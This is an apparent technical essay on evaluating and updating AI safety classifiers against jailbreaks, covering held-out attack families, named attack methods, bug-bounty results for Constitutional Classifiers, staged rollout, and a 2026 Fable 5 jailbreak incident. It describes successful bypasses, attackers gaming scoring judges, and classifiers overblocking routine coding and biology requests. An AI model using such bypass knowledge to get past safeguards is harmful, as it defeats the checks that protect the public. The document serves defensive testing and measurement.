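Khan and P (2026) provide evidence in *Antares-Smaug* that this kind of test finds weaknesses that others miss. They studied a separate classifier, though not a safety classifier. It chooses between given options, such as categories for a customer's message. They trained it on attacks from some families, tested it on others, and compared it with a control model trained on the same number of extra examples without attacks. The control matters because additional training can change the results whatever the examples contain.

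Attacks from new families that insert misleading sentences succeeded 33% of the time against the control and 3% of the time against the model trained on attacks. Attacks that altered individual characters in new ways succeeded 25% of the time against the control and 20% against the trained model, even though the training attacks had included some character changes. A single average over all the new attacks would have hidden this difference. All the data were synthetic, and each attack family contained only a few handwritten templates.

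Averages within a family of attacks can also understate the risk. A typical new attack string from Khan and P's collection succeeded against the retrained model 5% of the time, but an attacker who could try 34 strings on each text and keep the best one succeeded 58% of the time.

Testing by family takes one training run for each family left out. A training run takes Sangfor six hours, so testing ten families would take 60 hours. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test every few rounds or after a change to the training method, rather than every round. The developer should also publish the list of families in the training data, as *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* proposes for protected models. Without that list, nobody else can tell whether a test attack was new to the classifier.

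### Unlike attackers

The loop should use attackers that work in different ways, and keep at least one for testing only. GCG optimises strings, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR rewrites requests based on the target model's answers, and people try things that none of these methods would produce. If the loop already uses PAIR, adding TAP brings less variety than adding GCG, because TAP also rewrites requests but explores several lines of rewriting instead of one.

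*CHASE* compared a protected model trained on stored PAIR attacks with one trained against an attacker that kept adapting. On one benchmark, training on stored attacks reduced AutoDAN's score from 0.618 to 0.539, while training against the adaptive attacker reduced it to 0.304. PAIR remained the hardest attack to stop. These results support training against attackers that respond to the defence, but they don't isolate the benefit of using several attackers.

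*DACE* (2026) tests protected models against several attackers not used in training, and also on the same harmful requests without any disguise. Undisguised requests are a useful check for classifiers too, because a classifier that has specialised in elaborate disguises may have become worse at catching plain harmful requests.

Developers should look at each attack's success rate separately. *EvoDefense* (2026) adapts a defence over up to ten rounds, and most of the gain came by the second. For one protected model, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 8.1% to 2.8% between the first and second rounds. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate against the same model stayed at 4.4% over those rounds, then rose to 6.6% by the fifth. The published percentages fit a test set of 320 prompts, in which case the increase is only seven successful attacks and could be chance. A developer who saw it should run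 more AutoDAN-Turbo attacks before starting another round.

### Harmless twins

To test whether a classifier is reacting to a prompt's form rather than its harmful content, the developer can pair each test attack with a harmless prompt in the same form. For a film script that asks how to make a poison, the harmless prompt might be an equally long script about making soup. The developer should also include a harmless script closer to the attack's subject, such as one in which a doctor treats someone for poisoning. A classifier that blocks the soup script is reacting to the form, while one that blocks the doctor script but not the soup script is reacting to the subject.

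*FORTRESS* (2025) uses pairs on a larger scale, with 500 expert-written attacks and a harmless version of each. When testing a classifier, the developer can count a pair as correct only if the classifier blocks the attack and allows the harmless version. A classifier that responds only to form gets no pairs right, because it gives both texts the same verdict. If attacks and harmless versions were scored separately, it could still have 100% recall.

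Training on twins also helps. Sangfor's guardrail largely stopped blocking harmless role-play after it was trained on examples of it. Adding just any harmless data may not be enough, because in the three-axis study no share of harmless data in the training set was enough to pass all three audits.

### Old attackers

The developer should keep old attackers as well as old attacks, because the attackers can generate new texts against the candidate. Rerunning a stored attack only tests whether the candidate still stops that text. In the R2D2 study, new GCG attacks revealed a weakness that the fixed set of attacks had not.

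A developer who uses a trained attacker should save a copy of it every few rounds. If the latest copy writes a narrower range of attacks, an earlier one may still write those it has dropped. Tava's measurements make this likely, but the study did not test whether training against earlier copies produces a better defence. Old copies take little compute to run, and the developer can compare how often their attacks succeed against the candidate and the incumbent. A candidate that stops the latest attacker more often than the incumbent does, but stops one from three rounds ago less often, has fixed one weakness and introduced another.

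## Showing that later versions are better

A classifier can pass its promotion rule ten times in a row without getting better at stopping new attacks. The rule compares each candidate with its predecessor on that round's tests. If every version gains three points on the attack families that were new in its round, the total gain is not 30 points, because each gain was measured on a different set of attacks. The tests may also get harder as the classifier improves, as happened in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), where people spent three rounds writing questions to fool a language model.

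The attackers also change between rounds. A new team may be less skilled than the last one, or an attacker model may have stopped varying its attacks, and either would make an unchanged classifier look stronger.

Some candidates also pass the test by luck. Suppose one candidate in five is really better than the version it would replace, and that 80% of the better ones pass, along with 5% of the rest. Out of 100 candidates, 16 better ones and 4 others would go into use, so a fifth of all releases would be no better than the versions they replaced.

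To show progress, the developer has to compare versions that are several rounds apart, on attacks that neither was trained on and at the same false-positive rate.

### Evidence from weak to strong

The table lists the usual kinds of evidence, with the weakest at the top.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own attacker succeeds less often | The classifier has learned to stop this attacker | The attacker has become narrower or weaker |
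| Later versions still block old attacks | Retraining has not undone earlier work | The classifier trained on those attacks |
| Later versions block more attacks from unseen families | Learning carries over to new techniques | The developer chose easy families |
| Fresh attackers need more effort | The classifier is harder to break even when people adapt to it | These attackers had less skill, time or reward |
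| Independent testers find the same | The result doesn't depend on the developer's choices | The testers had little time or tested another version |

An experiment in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the first row is so weak. The experiment used protected models, not separate classifiers. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to attacks of that kind. But 51% of disguised requests from a public collection succeeded against it, compared with 27% against a model trained against an attacker that kept adapting.

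Even weak evidence can disprove a claim of progress. If a new version misses attacks that earlier versions stopped, the developer can't call it better overall, no matter how long new attackers took to break it.

### Every version against every round's attacks

A developer who keeps old versions runnable can test each of them on the attacks from every round. The test should include both successful and failed attacks. If it included only the successful ones, each version would score zero on the attacks written against it.

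In the invented examples below, attackers target v0 in round 1, v1 in round 2, and so on. Each version was trained on the attacks from all earlier rounds. The figures are the percentage of attacks blocked, with every version set to the same false-positive rate. Bold figures are for attacks written against that version.

Here the developer is only patching:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
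|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | **40** | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| v1 | 95 | **40** | 41 | 40 |
| v2 | 95 | 96 | **41** | 40 |
| v3 | 94 | 95 | 96 | **41** |

Each version blocks nearly every attack in its training data, but v3 blocks new attacks no more often than v0. Sangfor's results are close to this pattern.

Forgetting shows up as a fall down a column:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
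| v0 | **40** | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| v1 | 95 | **50** | 48 | 47 |
| v2 | 78 | 95 | **58** | 56 |
| v3 | 60 | 76 | 95 | **65** |

The classifier now blocks 60% of round 1 attacks, down from 95%, and those attacks may be public by now. A developer who looked only at the latest attacks would miss this drop and report steady progress, because the bold figures rise from 40 to 65.

General improvement looks like this:

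| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | **40** | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| v1 | 95 | **55** | 51 | 48 |
| v2 | 95 | 96 | **68** | 63 |
| v3 | 96 | 95 | 96 | **78** |

The last column matters most because none of these versions has trained on the attacks from round 4. Each version blocks more of them than the one before. The top row shows whether the attackers have changed, because v0 never changes. Its block rate fell from 40% to 33%, which means the attacks have become harder. If it had risen to 78% instead, the attackers would have become weaker, and the same bold figures would not be evidence of progress.

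With 200 attacks per round, each figure is uncertain by up to seven points, and by more if many of the attacks are variants of one another. The developer should therefore look for trends across several cells. The table is also biased against the newest version, because the attackers in round 4 searched for weaknesses in v3, and some of what they found may not work on v0. Having people search for new attacks on each version removes this bias.

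### How long an attacker needs

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues measured how long people took to break successive versions of a classifier. The classifier filtered the output of a story-writing model and had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. After training a baseline version, they added examples from three kinds of attack in turn: stories contractors wrote by hand, GPT-3 paraphrases of those stories, and stories contractors rewrote with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. They trained all versions on the same number of examples, so the later ones had no advantage from extra data.

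Contractors then attacked a randomly chosen version each day, without knowing which. Other people confirmed that each successful story contained an injury. For each version, Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time spent, including time spent on failed attempts, by the number of successes. With the tool, the average time per success rose from 13 minutes against the baseline to 26 against the final version. In a smaller comparison without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes.

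The final version wrongly rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences, compared with 25.5% for the baseline, so it had not simply become stricter. Rates this high are tolerable only because the story model can write another sentence, and a chat service could not use such a filter. An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement, because every version missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries from normal stories.

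Ziegler and colleagues also ran each version on the attacks written against the others. Later versions missed fewer of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks aimed at the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that retraining had introduced few of the final version's weaknesses.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the doubled times. The final version had trained on the same kinds of attack that the contractors used to test it, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles new techniques. The contractors' successes against the stronger versions also tended to be borderline cases. The researchers managed to construct blatant ones when they used the tool themselves, so a skilled attacker might have needed less than 26 minutes.

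### Twenty rounds of adversarial data

Three rounds are too few to show whether a loop keeps working. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran one for twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their language model judged whether a sentence followed from a paragraph, a task unrelated to safety. Three separate groups of online workers wrote training examples about the same ten paragraphs, 550 per group in each round. One group wrote without a model. Another earned bonuses for fooling a model that stayed the same, and the third earned them for fooling a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts then wrote a test set of about 1,000 sentences without a model.

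For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the best model. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a developer who had stopped there would have concluded that adversarial data was a waste of money. By round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on data from the group with the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

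The gain was limited to those ten paragraphs. On two outside datasets, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they started from. A safety classifier with the same pattern would improve over twenty rounds on the harms covered by the loop but not on other harms.

The group with the unchanging model also served as a control. Its members fooled the model about equally often in every round, while workers facing the retrained model succeeded less often over time. So the decline came from the retraining, not from workers losing skill or interest. A developer can do the same by giving a few attackers the original version in each round. This works like the top row of the tables above, except that the attackers can adapt to the original version.

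### Why progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that a loop like this can stop improving after three rounds. Their model of the loop has three steps:

1. The developer trains a classifier on a mixture of data, and it gets at most a share $\varepsilon$ of that mixture wrong.
2. People find everything the classifier gets wrong in the full population of cases.
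3. The developer adds these errors to the mixture as a new batch and trains again.

The final verdict on each case is a majority vote of all the versions. If training were perfect ($\varepsilon = 0$), no version would repeat an earlier version's mistake. At most one of any three versions could then be wrong about a case, so the vote would always be right.

With imperfect training, and starting data that resembles the full population, the error of three versions voting together is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. That is a large gain over a single classifier when $\varepsilon$ is small. But Shirali and colleagues also show that more rounds can't guarantee an error below

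$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

however the developer weights the batches or the votes. For $\varepsilon$ = 5%, this floor is about 0.03%.

A later version can forget how to handle old failures because each batch makes up a smaller share of the training mixture as more batches are added. With 20 equally weighted batches, each makes up 5% of the mixture, so a classifier that is allowed 5% errors can get one entire batch of old failures wrong and still count as well trained.

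This result describes the worst case, so a particular loop may do better. To see what happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated 100 loops on an image dataset and 50 on a language dataset. They kept only examples that one classifier had already labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error levelled off above zero on both datasets. This is consistent with the improvement that Wallace and colleagues saw over twenty rounds, since their best model still got 15.6% of the test wrong and had plenty of room to improve.

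Wrong labels make stalling worse. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases have random labels, every version appears to fail on them, and people keep collecting them as errors. These cases soon make up a substantial part of the training data, even if they are rare in the population.

The developer can lower the error further by running three loops of three rounds each, starting each new loop from the failures of the earlier loops, and combining the results by vote. If the starting data is representative, the error is then at most proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, but this design requires nine rounds of data collection and nine classifiers.

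Most developers release only the newest version of a safety classifier, and the theory gives no guarantee for that version alone. The theory also assumes a fixed population of cases, but attackers invent new ones. For both reasons, the results of a real update loop are less certain than these bounds suggest.

### From one Constitutional Classifier to the next

Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers describe how paid outsiders attacked several versions of a safety classifier. The classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models use it to write the training examples, so the developer can respond to a new threat by editing the list.

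For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A judge model scored each answer against a list of expected facts, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

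The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the system (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. One report had seemed to succeed on all ten, but a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

This was the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a held-out set of attacks, but no people tried to break it. Quoting the thousands of hours of testing alongside the 0.38-point increase is therefore misleading, because the first figure comes from the prototype and the second from the later version.

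Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four later systems, all with far lower refusal rates. A serious failure here is an attack that gets past the safeguards on more than five of eight questions.

| | Two classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attackers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
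| Serious failures | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Failures per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Live traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |

The first system repeats the 2025 design, with one classifier for requests and one for answers. Attackers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. The prototype of the same design had withstood attack while refusing 44% of traffic. Part of its success probably came from its very low threshold for refusing, although the questions, the bounty and the underlying models had also changed.

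The exchange classifier checks each answer together with its request. The cascade also does this, but in two stages. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, and only the larger one can block. Because a false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computing time, the small classifier can run on little compute and be fairly inaccurate.

In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. It calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's activations, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights. On about 7,000 stored attacks, the larger classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with the small classifier's, which would explain why combining the probe and the larger classifier worked better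 than using either alone. However, the probe depends on the protected model, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that its threshold needs checking whenever that model changes.

### Is the improvement real?

The clearest gain is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, a comparison that doesn't depend on a handful of rare events. The design accounts for only part of this reduction, because in the cascade, a newer and more efficient large classifier cut the computing power needed by a factor of three on its own.

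The record on harmless use is less impressive than Anthropic's announcement of the final system suggests. The announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.38% was an increase of 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the two-classifier system in the table, but higher than the cascade's. These rates also come from different periods and include any real attacks that the systems blocked, so they are only approximate false-positive rates.

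On robustness, Anthropic says that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. The rate did fall by 53%, but it rests on two failures. At the old rate, the attackers would have found about 4.2 in 226,000 queries. To test the difference, take the 15 failures from both systems together. If the systems were equally robust, each failure would have a chance of 226/921, or 24.5%, of belonging to the exchange classifier, which received that share of the queries. The chance of two or fewer is then

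$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.245^{k}\, 0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

If the two systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur one time in four. The data are consistent with anything from a 95% fall in the failure rate to a doubling. To have an 80% chance of confirming a drop of this size, Cunningham and colleagues would have needed about 1.75 million queries against each system.

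Even the 0.25 assumes that the queries are independent, which they aren't. One person working on one attack may send thousands of similar queries, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The same calculation gives a p-value of 0.11 for the cascade and 0.15 for the final system, each against the two-classifier system. If all three later systems count as one, with 8 failures in 993,000 queries, it is about 0.045. Grouping them makes some sense, as all three check answers together with requests. But it is easy to find such a grouping after seeing the results, and the test conditions had changed by then:

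- The protected model was different in three of the four columns. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little between the first two systems, because the classifier mainly determines how robust the whole system is.
- From the cascade on, four of the eight questions were new, and attackers received practice questions with their scoring lists. This should have made successful attacks easier to develop.
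- The top reward rose to $35,000, but attacks that worked on fewer questions earned less than before. People may therefore not have bothered to report some attacks that would have counted as serious failures.
- Queries no longer used up the attackers' credits. If people sent more of them for each hour of thought, the failure rate per query would fall even if the classifier hadn't improved.

The number of queries depends on the classifier, because the count leaves out users who had 5% or less of their queries blocked.

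Discovery times give some independent support. The one attack that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four that did so against its predecessor took an average of 27 hours. If such times follow an exponential distribution, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. This is suggestive, but the hours are one person's estimates of their own time. The trend also didn't continue with the next system, the cascade, where a serious failure took an average of 33 hours to find, less than for the exchange classifier.

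For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues report 1,736 hours of attacks and one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. They point out that the quickest serious failure took less time to find in every other system. This comparison favours systems with few failures. If every discovery took 30 hours on average, the quickest of 13 would take only about two hours. The average time per discovery also leaves out the time spent by everyone who found nothing. Dividing all 1,736 hours by the one failure, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their contractors' time, better measures the effort needed. But with a single failure, the true average could lie anywhere between about 310 and 70,000 hours, and the other three systems have no comparable totals.

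Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but this would be stronger evidence if the test had been longer. If the final system were no harder to jailbreak than the two-classifier system, attackers would find an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would find none about a third of the time.

The cascade shows why such a result needs confirmation from others. The bounty produced no attack that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert attackers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. They also thank the British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but do not report what these testers found. The public evidence for the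 final system is therefore only of the second-strongest kind.

The later systems use far less compute than the two classifiers they replaced and are probably harder to break, though these tests can't show how much harder.

### Gains that exist only for the judge

All these counts also depend on how attacks are scored. In the 2025 bounty, the best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write answers long enough to earn points by length alone. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness to a criminal warranted. If a developer corrects a scoring fault like this between two versions, the number of successful attacks will fall even if the classifier is unchanged, so the answers from both versions need to be scored the same way.

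The opposite error, where the judge takes harmful answers for harmless ones, is more dangerous in a loop because the judge often labels the training data as well. As with the anti-gambling warnings described earlier, a classifier that copies the judge's mistakes will look perfect when the same judge scores it. Further rounds can't correct these mistakes because the loop never records them as failures.

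In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. During training, a judge model called WildGuard labeled whether each request and answer was harmful and whether the defender had refused. Higher WildGuard scores might therefore have meant only that the model had learned to produce text that WildGuard scored well, so Liu and colleagues checked for this.

They trained a second version of one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and ran the same tests on both versions. The second version did better on 8 of 11 measures. On WildGuard's own set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time against it, compared with 17.9% against the version trained with WildGuard and 30.3% against the original model. If the gains had come from fitting one judge's scoring, changing the judge should have reduced them. However, the second version did slightly worse on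 two measures, both about answering harmless requests. The two judges might also miss the same kinds of harm.

Next, they attacked the trained models with methods that adapt to the target, and had other judges score the results. For the same model, trained with WildGuard, the attack success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% with PAIR and from 55.5% to 33.6% with AutoDAN. With X-Teaming, where GPT-4o was the judge, it fell only from 88% to 80%. The improvement held when the judge changed, but its size varied widely. The reason for this variation is unclear because the attack method changed along with the judge.

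Finally, Liu and colleagues used four benchmarks with fixed labels for which requests a model should refuse. They write that Self-RedTeam improved the results on all four, but their figures show that one of the Llama models refused 95.8% of harmful requests on StrongREJECT after training, down from 97.1% before. Fixed labels also specify only what the model should do, so the evaluation still needs a way to decide whether a given answer is a refusal.

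A developer of a safety classifier can run similar checks without training anything. A second judge from another company rescores the stored answers for the oldest and newest versions. People also read a random sample of answers from each version, including answers that the first judge marked as harmless, without knowing which version each answer came from. If the first judge's scores show attack success falling from 20% to 5%, but the readers find a fall from 22% to 15%, the developer should report the readers' figures and replace or retrain the first judge before the next round.

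## Releasing a version, watching it and making exceptions

A new version that has passed every test can still fail in use, because the tests contain only the traffic and attacks that the developer collected. The developer therefore releases it in steps and keeps the old version ready to restore.

### From shadow deployment to full traffic

In a shadow deployment, the candidate labels live requests and the system records its verdicts, but only the incumbent can block. Anthropic measured the refusal rates of later Constitutional Classifiers this way. The two versions will agree on most requests, so reviewers only need to read the rest. On a million requests, the verdicts might look like this:

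| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 87 | 763 |
| Only the incumbent flags it | 3 | 147 |
| Only the candidate flags it | 8 | 242 |

By reading 400 requests, the reviewers learn that the candidate catches five more harmful requests per million and wrongly flags 95 more harmless ones.

The candidate's verdicts in shadow mode don't affect users, so nobody rephrases a request or looks for a way around the candidate in response. In a long conversation, the developer should count only the candidate's first flag, because a real block at that point would have changed the rest of the conversation.

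Next, the candidate handles a small share of the traffic, perhaps 5%, and then a larger one. The developer should assign each account to one version, because if each request went to a version at random, an attacker could resend the same text until it reached the version that let it through. Someone with several accounts can still do this, so the two versions shouldn't run side by side for longer than necessary.

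At each stage, the developer also sends stored attacks through the live system on every product. This tests how the classifier was installed more than the classifier itself. It can reveal a wrong threshold or a product where the classifier isn't running at all, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### What live traffic shows and what it hides

With ten million requests a day, a 5% release covers 500,000. If the candidate flags twice as many as expected, the developer will know within an hour or so. But missed attacks, as mentioned earlier, hardly change the flag rate, which is

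$$\text{flag rate} = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

where $\pi$ is again the share of harmful requests, $R$ recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. With one harmful request in 10,000, 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the flag rate is 0.109%. If recall dropped to zero, it would still be 0.100%, and the developer might put the difference down to a quiet week.

Random review doesn't help much either. The candidate misses five of the 50 harmful requests in that day's 500,000. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of the requests it allowed would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of the five.

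To find the misses, the developer therefore needs a second detector. In 2025, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline to find possible jailbreaks. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and false positives. When a developer learns of a new technique, it can also search this stored traffic to see whether anyone has already used it. It can't do this for customers whose data it doesn't keep, a group that Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* enlarged in September 2026.

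Appeals reveal wrongful blocks within days, but only if users know that a classifier has intervened. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against using it to develop rival AI models, which limited the model's responses without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later apologised and made it visible. Until then, users affected by mistake weren't told that there was anything to appeal.

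The developer should also record how late in a session each flag comes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a test in which the model tried to write software exploits. Its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns. A version that flagged the same sessions ten turns later would have the same flag rate but give an attacker more help.

### When to go back

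As with the promotion rule, the developer should set the conditions for going back in advance. They might look like this:

| Measure | Known after | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at busy times | Minutes | It exceeds the limit for ten minutes |
| Stored attacks sent through the live system | Minutes | Attacks that the candidate blocked in testing get through |
| Flag rate, by product and language | Hours | It is 50% higher than in shadow deployment |
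| Reviewed sample of flags | A day | The estimated false-positive rate exceeds the budget |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 flags | Days | They are twice as common as with the incumbent |
| Missed attacks that reviewers or outsiders find | Weeks, if ever | The incumbent would have blocked them |

Software can act automatically on measurements that are available within minutes or hours. To be able to return to the incumbent, the developer has to keep it loaded with its own threshold. If the incumbent reads the protected model's activations, the developer also has to keep the version of that model it was set up for. An attack that both versions miss is not a reason to go back. If the candidate fixes a publicly known weakness, going back exposes it again, so the developer needs an alternative, such as sending the affected kind of request to a less capable model.

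None of this works without a record of what each version is. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, includes headings for monitoring after release, incident response and record keeping in its template for developers' safety frameworks. For a classifier, the record should contain:

- the training data, with the source of each batch and anything the developer removed
- the version of the written policy and of the protected model
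- the threshold on each product
- every test result, including those of rejected candidates
- the attack families in the training data and those kept out of it
- who approved the release, and which version to go back to

The developer can publish part of this. For example, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 opens with a list of changes. The entry for 11 June 2026 records that the hidden safeguard now passes requests to another model, and lists the sections Anthropic rewrote as a result.

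### Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with classifiers that screen for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Before the launch, outside attackers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none.

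Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

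Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic called it narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the government pointed to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

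Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but its announcement includes no test results.

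### The new classifier under a strict rule

| Condition | What Anthropic reported | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the reported technique | Over 99% of cases | Yes |
| Better on attack families never trained on | No figure | Not shown |
| No worse on old attacks | No figure | Not shown |
| No worse on harmless use | More flags on routine coding and debugging, no figure | No |

A strict promotion rule would have rejected this release. A rule with a fixed false-positive budget might have allowed it if the increase was small enough, but without a published figure, nobody outside Anthropic can tell. The extra flags are also errors under Anthropic's own policy, which lists debugging and secure coding among the uses its classifiers are not meant to block.

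Even a small increase in false flags can be very noticeable in coding, where one session may contain hundreds of requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of sessions with 200 requests. At 0.2%, it will interrupt 33%.

The 99% figure has limits too. An attacker who gets through 1% of the time needs about 69 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, although Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. More importantly, the figure applies to a technique the classifier was built to stop, so, as with Sangfor's guardrail, it is little evidence about other techniques.

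There was still a good case for an exception. People outside the company knew about the hole, and it could lead to severe harm because the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. A wrongly flagged user in the apps still got an answer from Opus 4.8. The incumbent was already offline, so most users would have had no access to Fable 5 without the stricter version.

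However, the fix may have been narrow, and its false alarms affected programmers who had done nothing wrong. Those who used the model through Anthropic's Messages API didn't get an automatic answer from Opus 4.8 by default, so a false alarm could stop their software. The fallback also weakens the safety argument, because Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report in Anthropic's own tests. A blocked attacker might have got much the same answer from it, unless its own safeguards refused. The new classifier would have added real protection only if it also blocked related requests where Fable 5 can do more than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic gives no figure for those requests.

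Releasing the new classifier was defensible because the model was offline. But Anthropic should have published the increase in false positives and a date for reducing it. It promised only to keep refining the classifier.

### Whether the false positives came down

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that an update to a different classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, the clearest figure published that summer. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained it.

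Some of this gain was easy to get, because Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), but gives no recall figure. A classifier that flagged 85% fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones, would have produced the same headline number. Professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

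Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It expects users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to see around 60% fewer interventions per session than before. Elsewhere in the announcement, it describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't the same thing. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The previous safeguards were meant to flag such requests, so those flags would disappear even if the classifier were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

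The flags added in the summer seem to have gone, though it took two months. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, before the new classifier existed. It also reports that the safeguards got the maximum score on a test of recall for harmful cybersecurity requests, which is more evidence than the biology post gives. The safeguards are still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5, another current model. By September, Anthropic was allowing everyone to do work very close to what the June classifier was trained to block.

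### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Whether a hole justifies an exception depends first on how much harm it makes possible. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging this in cybersecurity, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Considerably speeds up the work of experts |
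| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (Cyber Jailbreak Severity), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors may raise the level, for example because the developer has no quick fix or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another one, but they may not lower it.

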